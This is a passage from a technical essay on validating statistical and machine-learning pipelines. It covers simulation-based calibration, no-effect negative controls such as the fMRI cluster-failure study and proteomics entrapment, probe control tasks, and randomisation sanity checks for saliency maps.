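Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that SBC misses this when it ranks only the parameters. Many statisticians had thought that SBC could never detect it. They split the simulated datasets by whether the average measurement was positive or negative. The ranks were far from uniform in both halves, but the two distortions cancelled when combined.

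They solve this by ranking a test quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters. The likelihood is the most useful one. The experimenter computes the probability of the simulated data under the true value and under each posterior draw, then ranks the results. If the draws come from the prior, the true value usually gives the data a higher likelihood than the draws do, so its rank is too high too often. If the draws come from the correct posterior, the ranks are still uniform, because the true value is one of L + 1 equivalent draws.

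Modrák and colleagues measured how quickly this works on a model with two unknown means. With three data points, checking the likelihood took a handful of simulations to detect software that ignored all the data, and about 20 to detect software that ignored one point. With 20 data points, ignoring one hardly changes the posterior, and checking the overall likelihood gave little sign of the fault even after 1,000 simulations. Checking the likelihood of the ignored point alone still revealed the fault fairly quickly. The overall likelihood check also caught software that got the spread of each mean right but left out the correlation between them, an error that ranks of the separate means cannot detect.

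In principle, every wrong posterior has some test quantity that would reveal the error. Modrák and colleagues prove this with the ratio of the correct posterior density to the computed one. Nobody can use that ratio in practice, because calculating it requires the correct posterior.

A case study adapted from a discussion on Stan's forum shows why the choice of quantity matters. The task was to sample *ordered simplexes*, lists of K proportions that add up to 1 and increase from first to last. The programmer has to build such a list out of simpler variables, v₁ to v_(K−1), and multiply the probability density by a Jacobian determinant. This factor corrects for the way the conversion stretches some regions of the space and squeezes others. Modrák and colleagues present three methods and invite the reader to find any errors. One method divides 1 and the exponentials of the variables by their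 sum, s = 1 + Σ exp(vᵢ). The derivation fills a page and ends with

det J = exp(Σ vᵢ) / s^(K−1)

The exponent should be K. The mistake is easy to make and hard to spot, and Modrák and colleagues think an informal check would probably have missed it because the results were only somewhat biased. Simulating the lists was simple because they only had to draw proportions from a standard distribution and sort them. With lists of four proportions, SBC flagged the faulty method within 400 simulations and passed the other two. After they corrected the exponent, SBC passed the faulty method too.

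This time, the ranks of the smallest proportion and of the prior density showed the error soonest. The likelihood took far longer because the mistake was in the prior. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking each parameter and the likelihood by default, then adding a few quantities that test the parts of the model that seem doubtful. Each added quantity also raises the chance of a false alarm.

Even correct software can return posteriors that barely differ from the prior if the data contain little information. Helzner ran 999 SBC simulations, and the ranks looked uniform for every parameter, including those that described the decision-maker's beliefs and utilities. But the simulated choices contained very little information about those beliefs and utilities, as the wide intervals in the recovery runs showed. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) therefore advise in *Simulations in Statistical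 Workflows* checking sharpness (how narrow the intervals are) as well as calibration.

Recovery can catch crude bugs and show whether a planned study could answer its question, although Simpson writes that it "literally checks nothing". A reader of Simpson's post objected that fitting simulated and real data catches many bugs in practice. For instance, some published algorithms fail when two data points have the same value, which often happens in real data but never in simulated continuous data. Simpson's claim is fair when a single recovery is taken as proof that the uncertainty estimates are correct.

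### Testing near the real data

SBC averages over the whole prior, and researchers often choose vague priors that allow many implausible datasets. In the blog post *Simulation-based calibration*, Gelman objects that the test may then miss the region that matters, the one around the real data. An algorithm could work across almost all of the prior but fail near the real data, or it could fail only on datasets that nobody will ever collect.

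Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Posterior SBC*. They fit the model to the real data, draw a "true" value from the posterior, and simulate new data from that value. They then fit the model again to the real and simulated data together and rank the "true" value among the new posterior draws. The argument for uniform ranks still holds because, in Bayesian analysis, the posterior from one dataset can serve as the prior for the next. Gelman suggests a similar test that refits the model to the simulated data alone, but notes that even correct software may not have the usual coverage in that version.

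Säilynoja and colleagues tried the method on a model of 50 groups with five measurements each. There are two standard ways to write this model, and they are mathematically equivalent. The *centred* version samples each group's mean directly, while the *non-centred* version samples how far each group lies from the overall mean. Ordinary SBC found nothing wrong with either version after 500 simulations. Posterior SBC, also with 500, found that the better version depended on the data:

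| Real dataset | Centred version | Non-centred version |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ a lot, little noise within groups | Well calibrated | Biased for the overall mean and for the spread between groups |
| Groups differ little, much noise within groups | Often overestimates the spread between groups | Mostly well calibrated, with a possible slight overestimate of the spread |

Stan's own diagnostics also gave warnings in these cases, so an attentive analyst would have known that something was wrong. The rank plots show the direction and size of the bias, which the warnings do not.

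Ordinary SBC can also point to a possible fault when posterior SBC finds none. This happened with a model of hare and lynx populations, where posterior SBC was based on the Hudson Bay Company's pelt records from 1900 to 1920. The prior had allowed many population histories that looked nothing like the records, and some of these were very hard to fit. They also wasted computing time, with ordinary SBC taking 6.5 hours for 250 simulations and posterior SBC taking 2.5 hours for 500.

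SBC may benefit neural networks most. In *amortised inference*, a network trains on simulated pairs of parameters and data, then produces a posterior for any new dataset in well under a second. It lacks convergence diagnostics like Stan's, but running SBC on it takes only seconds. Säilynoja and colleagues trained networks for two models of human decision-making, and both passed ordinary SBC. When they tested the networks near two real datasets, one network was badly miscalibrated on the average time a person takes to encode what they see.

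Posterior SBC uses the software under test to produce the "true" values, so a biased algorithm could pass if its bias stayed consistent as data were added. Säilynoja and colleagues think this is very unlikely. Software that ignores the data is an exception, because it returns the prior both times and so passes on parameter ranks. Ranking the likelihood, which they also do, would catch this error. They describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the result.

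### Cost, exactness and a single simulation

One of Gelman's other, more general objections is that SBC takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 simulations mean fitting the model 1,000 times before the real analysis begins. Researchers often run fewer. *The Three Hundred Project* (2026), a study that uses simulated galaxy clusters to test a way of measuring how fast the universe is expanding, ran SBC on 200 simulated datasets. By the rule of 20 simulations per bar, that is enough for a histogram with ten bars, which would show a large bias but not a subtle one. Amortised inference avoids most of this computation, and Amerio (2026) includes SBC as a built-in diagnostic in *GenSBI*, a software library for this kind of inference.

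Gelman also objects that SBC tests whether the draws are exactly right, when nearly every algorithm is approximate. With enough simulations, almost any software would fail, and a pass may mean only that the experimenter ran too few. INLA's results for Kenya, for example, were biased, but too slightly to matter there. Gelman would rather measure the size of the error, perhaps as the difference between the posterior mean and the true value, divided by the posterior standard deviation.

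*Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) also uses the simulations to correct the intervals. This correction can introduce its own error. The closely related *Approximate posterior calibration* reports that recalibrating with data simulated from the posterior gives less weight to the prior than an exact analysis would.

Gelman defends using a single informal simulation for everyday work. The experimenter sets the parameters to reasonable values, simulates one dataset, fits the model and checks whether the estimates are roughly right. One run reveals many errors because they are severe enough to make the estimates explode or get stuck far from the true values. If the model has many groups, the experimenter can also count how many of the intervals for the group-level parameters contain the true values.

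This is compatible with the warning from Talts and colleagues, whose example shows that one simulation cannot distinguish a correct posterior from one that is three times too wide. A single simulation can still expose an estimate that is off by a factor of a thousand, so it makes sense to start with one, fix any problems it reveals, and save the hundreds of runs for software that appears to work.

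### Errors that the simulator shares

All these tests compare a program that generates data with one that analyses them. They detect an error only if it makes the two inconsistent. Cook and colleagues say the data-generating program is easier to write and is "presumed to be programmed correctly", though they acknowledge that an apparent error in the analysis could come from the generator.

SBC misses an error that the simulator and the analysis share. Suppose an analyst wants a prior with a variance of 10 and enters 10 in Stan, which expects a standard deviation, so the variance becomes 100. If the mistake is only in the analysis, the simulated values come from a narrower prior than the one in the fitted model, and SBC can show the mismatch. If the analyst misunderstands Stan's notation and makes the same mistake in the simulator, the two programs agree and the ranks are uniform, so the analyst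 validates a model they did not intend to use. A bug in a function that both programs call has the same effect.

Cook and colleagues suggest checking the simulator separately by comparing its output with values calculated by hand, such as the mean and variance of the simulated data. In this example, a variance near 100 instead of 10 would reveal the mistake. It also helps if a second person writes the simulator from a written description of the model, without looking at the analysis code.

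Both programs can be correct even when the model is wrong about the real data. If the model assumes independent errors but the real errors are correlated, the simulated errors will be independent and the programs will still pass SBC. Talts and colleagues recommend a separate test for this, the *posterior predictive check*, in which the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and looks for differences from the real data.

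*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) tested inference methods when the simulator and the real process differ, running SBC with 1,000 held-out pairs of parameters and observations that did not come from the simulator. On a simple Gaussian problem, neural networks trained only on simulated data gave ranks that were not uniform, while the other methods, which had also used 1,000 calibration examples, gave ranks close to uniform.

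## Running the pipeline where there is nothing to find

A pipeline that recovers every planted effect may also report effects where there are none. To check for this, experimenters run it on data without an effect, as the Kepler team did with inverted and scrambled light curves. Those methods relied on knowing the shape of a transit. More general methods include shuffling the labels that the analysis tries to explain, splitting one group at random and comparing the halves, and adding to a search items that cannot be in the sample.

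| Method | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling labels | Every measurement, and the number of items with each label | The link between labels and measurements, and any pattern in which items share a label |
| Splitting one group | Each member's data, with all its internal correlations | Every systematic difference between groups, including unwanted ones, such as different testing dates |
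| Adding impossible items | The real data and any real effects in them | Nothing, but the search has more candidates than usual |

A machine-learning team could train one configuration with 20 random seeds, split the runs into two groups of ten, and compare the groups. The runs would differ as much as real runs do, and any "improvement" would be a false alarm.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. When a pipeline calculates p-values correctly, those from no-effect data are uniform:

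P(p ≤ α | no effect) = α, for every α between 0 and 1

When there is no effect to find, 5% of runs should give a p-value below 0.05, 1% should give one below 0.01, and a histogram of the p-values should be flat. Too many small p-values mean the pipeline is producing excess false alarms, while too few mean its test is too conservative and will miss real effects. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes many runs. At the 0.05 threshold, a sound pipeline could easily show a rate from 1% to 9% over 100 runs, but over 1,000 runs the range narrows to about 3.6% to 6.4%.

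### Shuffles that remove too much

Suppose a team tests whether polite wording helps a language model. It writes ten polite prompts and ten blunt ones, each about a different problem, and samples 100 answers to each prompt. Politeness makes no difference, and the model gets a given prompt right either every time or never. The model solves ten of the 20 prompts. The team's script compares the 1,000 polite answers with the 1,000 blunt ones as if they were all independent, so a gap of 4.4 percentage points counts as significant.

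To check the script, the team shuffles the labels "polite" and "blunt" among the 2,000 answers. Each group then gets close to 500 correct answers, and the script reports a false effect in about 5% of shuffles, so the team concludes that the script works. But in the real experiment, all 100 answers to a prompt share a label. Shuffling single answers removes the correlation between answers to the same prompt, so the check misses that the script handles this correlation badly. If the team instead shuffles the labels among the 20 prompts, the groups match only when each gets five of the ten solved prompts, which happens in 34% of shuffles. In the other 66%, the groups differ by at least 20 percentage points and the script reports an effect of politeness.

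A shuffle should therefore move labels between the same units that the real experiment assigned them to. Those units are whole prompts in this example, and whole training runs in a comparison of training methods. When two models answer the same questions, randomly swapping their names within each question keeps question difficulty equal for both.

The shuffle must also come before any step that uses the labels. Poldrack's test exposed the leak in the gene-selection code only because he shuffled first. If he had shuffled the labels after selecting the genes, accuracy would have been near 50% and he would have missed the leak.

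### Brain scans with invented tasks

The best-known test on no-effect data comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Analysts look for voxels whose signal follows the timing of a task. Testing so many voxels would produce many false positives, so the software limits the *familywise error rate*, the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain, usually to 5%. The most common method marks every voxel whose p-value is below a chosen threshold, then keeps only the clusters too large to be due to chance.

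Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the three main fMRI software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans of healthy people at rest. They invented task timings, such as ten seconds of activity followed by ten seconds of rest, and analysed the scans as if the people had followed them. According to an earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), they drew 20 or 40 people at random, then tested whether the group showed activation or whether two random halves of it differed. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and counted the analyses that found anything. The 2016 study ran about 3 million analyses.

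| Method | Analyses that reported an effect (5% expected) |
|---|---|
| Testing each voxel separately | 5% or less |
| Clusters of voxels with p < 0.001 | Mostly 5–15% |
| Clusters of voxels with p < 0.01 | Mostly 15–40%, at worst 70% |
| Rule of thumb: p < 0.001 and at least ten voxels | 50–90% |
| Permutation test | About 5%, with exceptions for single groups |

The main cause seems to have been the packages' assumption that the correlation between noise in nearby voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve. In real scans the correlation falls more slowly, so chance produces larger clusters than the packages' models predict. The permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling the real data to measure how large chance clusters get. Most earlier validations had used simulated scans, which cannot reveal the error if the simulated noise is based on the same assumption.

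The work also exposed a 15-year-old bug in AFNI. One of its programs simulates noise to decide how large a cluster must be to count as significant. When smoothing the noise, the program treated everything outside the simulated volume as zero, which made the required size slightly too small. AFNI's maintainers fixed the bug in May 2015 and measured its effect in Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*. It had added less than about two percentage points to the false-alarm rate at the strict voxel threshold and less than about five at the loose one. Some commentators had blamed the bug for invalidating 15 years of research.

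Cox and colleagues also object to the widely quoted figure of 70%, which was the worst of more than 3,000 results and did not come from AFNI. Judged by its worst result, the permutation test would have a rate of "up to 40%". The table's typical ranges for the two cluster thresholds come from Cox and colleagues and are a better summary. But even 15–40% is three to eight times the stated rate.

*Cluster failure* originally said that its results questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies, which was roughly the number of all fMRI papers. Nichols withdrew that number within weeks in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, and made a rough estimate of the papers that had used the loose threshold:

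40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The estimate multiplies the shares of papers that had original data, corrected for multiple tests, used clusters, and set the threshold at 0.01 or looser. Another 13,000 or so papers had not corrected for multiple tests. The journal first declined to publish a correction, then agreed. *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), by the same three researchers, puts the estimate at about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

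Even among those studies, the false-alarm rate measures how often a method reports an effect when there is none, not what share of findings are false. Many studies examine strong effects that a better method would also find. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?* (2016) reanalysed the real task data that Eklund and colleagues had used and, based on the share of clusters likely to be false, judged most of the originally reported ones trustworthy.

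### When the no-effect data contain an effect

Critics questioned whether the resting scans were really free of effects. One objection was that a shared reaction to being in the scanner might line up with the invented timing, which was the same for everyone. When Eklund and colleagues gave each person a different random timing, the false-alarm rates stayed about the same or rose.

In the scans from one site, Oulu, even the permutation test raised too many false alarms on single groups. The signal around a large vein at the top of the brain sometimes correlated with the invented timings, in the same place in many people. The test had detected a real signal, but one unrelated to brain activity. Comparisons between two random groups were unaffected because the vein was in both. After the researchers trained a cleaning program to recognise the artefacts in the Oulu scans, the permutation test's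 false-alarm rate fell to about 5%. The false alarms were a useful warning because the same vein signal could have affected a real study at Oulu.

A similar problem arose in Xun (2026), *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, a study of small language models with a built-in set of memory slots. The study tested whether training with labels for different types of evidence made the slots specialise by type. Models trained without those labels served as the negative control, and their score had to be within two standard deviations of zero. Xun added this rule after a leaky pipeline produced significant results when there was no effect.

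The controls passed with models of 22.6 million parameters. At 125 million, one control scored 2.38, and a retrained copy scored 3.89. Xun shuffled the labels five times to check whether the pipeline was at fault, and got scores between −1.72 and 1.36, which suggested that it was sound. The larger control models had developed some specialisation, so scoring above zero was no longer enough. Xun added a requirement that the trained models also score clearly higher than each control.

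### Entrapment

Adding impossible items suits pipelines that return a list of discoveries. Biologists who study proteins call this *entrapment*. They cut the proteins in a sample into short chains called peptides, and a mass spectrometer breaks the peptides into fragments and records their spectra. Software matches the spectra to a list of candidate peptides and reports the matches that score well. Users typically set the *false discovery rate* (FDR) to 1%, so on average 1% of the reported items should be wrong. The *false discovery proportion* (FDP) is the share of a given list that is actually wrong, which nobody can observe directly.

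In an entrapment test, the evaluator expands the list of candidates with peptides that cannot be in the sample. These may come from another species or be shuffled versions of the original candidates. The software receives no labels identifying the added peptides, and every one it reports is an error.

Let N_E be the number of added peptides that the software reports, N_T the number of original candidates it reports, and r the number of added candidates for each original one. All N_E are wrong, and so are some of the N_T. If a wrong match is equally likely to land on any candidate, then for every r wrong matches to added peptides there is about one to an original. That makes about N_E / r wrong originals, and

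FDP ≈ N_E (1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E)

Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) call this the combined estimate in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*. They prove that, under an assumption similar to the one above, it is on average too high rather than too low. It can be too high because an original peptide that is in the sample cannot be a wrong match, so fewer than N_E / r of the originals may be wrong.

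They found two other estimates in use. Suppose the software reports 990 original peptides and 10 added ones, with r = 1:

| Estimate | Formula | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | N_E (1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E) | 2.0% | That a tool controls its errors |
| Lower bound | N_E / (N_T + N_E) | 1.0% | That a tool fails to control them |
| Sample | (N_E / r) / N_T | 1.0% | Neither |

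The lower bound counts only false matches to the added peptides. A developer who relied on it could approve a tool with a stated error rate of 1% and an actual rate of nearly 2%. The sample estimate is invalid because it excludes the added peptides, although the software set its cut-off for a list that included them. It is usually too low, but in unusual cases can be too high. Of 17 published entrapment analyses that Wen and colleagues reviewed, only three gave valid evidence that a tool controlled its errors.

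The combined estimate can be so cautious that it fails to confirm that a sound tool is sound. Wen and colleagues therefore propose a paired estimate, which matches each original peptide with one shuffled version. For each pair in which the shuffled version outscored its original, the estimate adds one to N_E if the original missed the cut-off and two if the original also made the list. The result is lower than the combined estimate, but they prove that it is still too high on average.

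They checked the estimates on a mixture of 18 known proteins by adding castor-bean peptides to the list of candidates, 636 for each genuine one. Any castor peptide in the results was an error, so they could count the errors directly. The combined and paired estimates agreed closely with the count, while the sample estimate was much too low.

They then tested three tools for *data-independent acquisition*, a method in which the spectrometer fragments many peptides at once, so their spectra overlap. With the FDR set to 1%, they called a result valid if the paired estimate was below the promised rate, invalid if the lower bound was above it, and inconclusive otherwise. (A precursor is a peptide with a particular electric charge.)

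| Tool | Level | Valid | Inconclusive | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | Precursors | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| DIA-NN | Proteins | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Spectronaut | Precursors | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Spectronaut | Proteins | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA | Peptides | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| EncyclopeDIA | Proteins | 0 | 0 | 4 |

No tool controlled its errors consistently. The worst precursor results came from single cells, where Spectronaut's error rate was between 3.8% and 7.6%. On the same data, DIA-NN reported 48% more precursors than it would have at a true error rate of about 1%. The extra precursors would have looked like an advantage in a benchmark that ranks tools by number of discoveries. Established tools for an older method, which fragments selected peptides separately, seemed to keep their error rates within the stated limits.

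One objection is that these tools already use shuffled peptides to estimate their own errors, so testing them with more shuffled peptides is circular. Wen and colleagues accept that this has some merit, but the lower bound requires only that the added peptides be absent from the sample, so the "invalid" verdicts stand.

Entrapment can also help locate a fault. *Scoring information integration with statistical quality control enhanced cross-run analysis* (2025) added peptides from a plant, *Arabidopsis*, and found that DIA-NN controlled its error rate until the step that transfers identifications from one run to others. After that step, the error rate was nearly three times what the tool reported.

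The added peptides must get through the early steps of the pipeline for the test to work. Some searches run in stages, and the first stage discards proteins that look unlikely. Yi and Fu (2026), in *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, warn that this stage can remove a disproportionate share of the added sequences. Few of them then reach the later stages, and a tool could pass the test without controlling its errors.

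Practice is improving. ProteoBench's *DIA Ion Entrapment*, a public benchmark still in alpha, applies the same three verdicts to results users submit. *ProjDIA*, a 2026 paper on a new search tool, reports the raw share of added peptides separately from the combined estimate.

### Control tasks for probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the activations may represent that property. But the activations usually reveal which word the network is reading, and a probe with enough capacity could memorise that "walk" is a verb.

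*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Shuffling the tags separately for every occurrence would have destroyed too much, as in the politeness example, because nothing learned in training would have helped with new sentences. Even a probe that memorised everything would have scored near chance.

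They define a probe's *selectivity* as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

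The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is which.

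A high score on a control task is harder to interpret than a false alarm. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech. That made it the least selective probe in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due only to the probe. The network's activations supply the identity of the word, so they also contribute to the score.

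Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one from random parts of speech in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did.

Some studies combine control tasks with other safeguards. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took internal states from two language models as they wrote out their reasoning. They copied each state into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained linear probes to predict this from the state alone. Besides running control tasks, they kept all the states for a question in either the training set or the test set. States from one chain of reasoning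 are strongly correlated, so a probe could otherwise have scored well by recognising a chain it had already seen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.84 for one model and 0.80 for the other.

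## Randomising the network to test explanations of it

Shuffled labels and resting brain scans are negative controls in which the data contain nothing to find. When studying a trained neural network, the experimenter can randomise the network instead. Replacing its weights with random numbers erases everything it learned, so a method meant to explain what it learned should then give a different answer.

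The best-known tests of this kind concern saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly determined a network's output. For a photo that a network classifies as a bird, the map is usually a picture of the same size in which the more important pixels are brighter. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so people tend to judge maps by eye, and one that outlines the bird looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, outlines the bird too. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, so it cannot explain any network's decision, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

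### Random weights and random labels

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photos, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). Starting with the layer nearest the output, they gave one layer at a time new random weights, making the maps again after each step, until the whole network was random. For Inception v3 this *cascading* randomisation took 17 stages. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others as trained, with similar results.

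| Method | How it makes the map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how fast the class score changes with each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Combines gradients and activations in the last convolutional layer into a coarse map | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Outline remains, signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the images | Outline remains, signs change |
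| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network | Map hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Map hardly changes |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM pass, while Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM fail. In one example, they made Guided Backprop maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays, before and after randomising all its weights. The maps were virtually indistinguishable, so someone using them to debug the network could not have told whether it had been trained.

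The second test randomises the labels before training, so the network has to memorise false ones. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps therefore cannot reflect a real relationship between images and labels. Gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. Guided Backprop's maps changed visibly too, but they still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

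The team compared maps using four measures. Two were rank correlations, one with the signs of the values and one without, which measure how similarly two maps order the pixels by importance. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The fourth compares the directions of edges, using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). The team also compared maps with random noise to see how unrelated pictures would score, and all four scores were near zero.

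The measures gave the most conflicting results for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. The bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers is a noisy version of the same image. On MNIST the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the network has learned. GradCAM passed overall, but by SSIM on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

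A very small network shows how edges can get into a map without any learning. It slides one 3 × 3 filter with weights w over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ a₍ᵢ₊ₖ, ⱼ₊ₘ₎ wₖₘ

where l is the network's output, k and m run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, a has the same value all round the pixel, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. This happens even when the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

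### When a faithful map should stay the same

The test treats an unchanged map as a sign that the method's output does not depend on the network, but critics have found other reasons why a map might not change.

The task can affect how much the maps for a trained and a random network differ. In an MNIST image the digit is the only object, so a random network may respond to it much as a trained one does. Both maps would then highlight the digit, and both could be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits, chosen at random, and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided Backprop's maps for an intact digit then differed clearly between the trained and random networks. In another, they put two photos side by side, such as an espresso and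 a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With either the plain gradient or Guided Backprop, maps for the random network highlighted both photos, while maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original failure may have been an artefact of the tasks, and that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Their evidence is mainly example maps for readers to judge by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warned against. Still, it shows that Guided Backprop can respond to training, so failing on one task doesn't mean a method fails on every task. The X-ray maps still can't be used to detect an untrained X-ray network.

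Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give a second reason, which applies while the lower layers are still intact. The network is then f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g the randomised upper part. If φ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever g is, so a faithful map should leave that pixel dark before and after randomisation. In one example, they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and randomised the rest. The surface of a lake stayed irrelevant, and the outline of a fish stayed prominent.

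Strong activations also tend to stay important after randomisation. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and the next layer weights them all at random. Binder and colleagues prove that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unaltered. When the team randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should hardly have changed either.

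These arguments weaken as the cascade approaches the input. Trained lower layers cannot explain why the X-ray maps stayed the same, because no trained layers remained. But the arguments do undermine the practice of giving a method more credit the sooner its maps change. For example, *GeoXplain* (2026), which presents a tool that makes saliency maps for weather-forecasting models, applied the cascade to a model called Aurora. The maps collapsed completely only when the randomisation reached the layers that read in the weather data.

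### Noise gets the best score

A map can also change for bad reasons. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise for every network, the covariance would be about zero and so would the factor. By this measure, the method would get an almost perfect score without looking at the network at all. Binder and colleagues argue that this favours gradient maps, because the gradients of deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise.

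They had begun their study because randomisation and an occlusion test ranked the methods differently. The occlusion test blurs the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how fast the network's score for the class falls. The score should fall quickly if the map identifies the regions that matter. On this test, Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order under randomisation. Occlusion has weaknesses too, since partly blurred photos are unlike those the network was trained on, and hiding regions in other ways gives different results. But it tests the trained network that people use, rather than a half-randomised one that nobody would deploy.

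Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the maps, not to compare methods that pass.

### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two variants of the original test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, aiming to make the scores more reliable. They call the original the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT).

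*Smooth MPRT* reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, then compares the averages for the original and randomised networks. It also randomises from the input upwards, so that trained lower layers cannot pass information on. Gradient-based maps changed less under randomisation than they had without averaging, while Guided Backprop's score hardly moved. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounted for only a small part of the gap.

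*Efficient MPRT* doesn't compare the two maps directly. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), with ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here e is the original map and ê is the map for the random network. To calculate the entropy ξ, the experimenter sorts a map's values into bins, and pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. A method that always returns noise has high entropy for both maps, so it correctly scores about zero. However, the bins don't record where the values are, so the score would also be zero if randomisation moved the bright area from the bird to the sky without changing its values.

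Guided Backprop moved above the gradient-based methods under this version. No method was best on every task, and random maps, included as a baseline, did not always come last. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests themselves by checking whether scores stayed stable under slight disturbances and reacted to severe ones. A perfect test would get 1. Over 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the original test averaged 0.61, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. The original was never the best of the three, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

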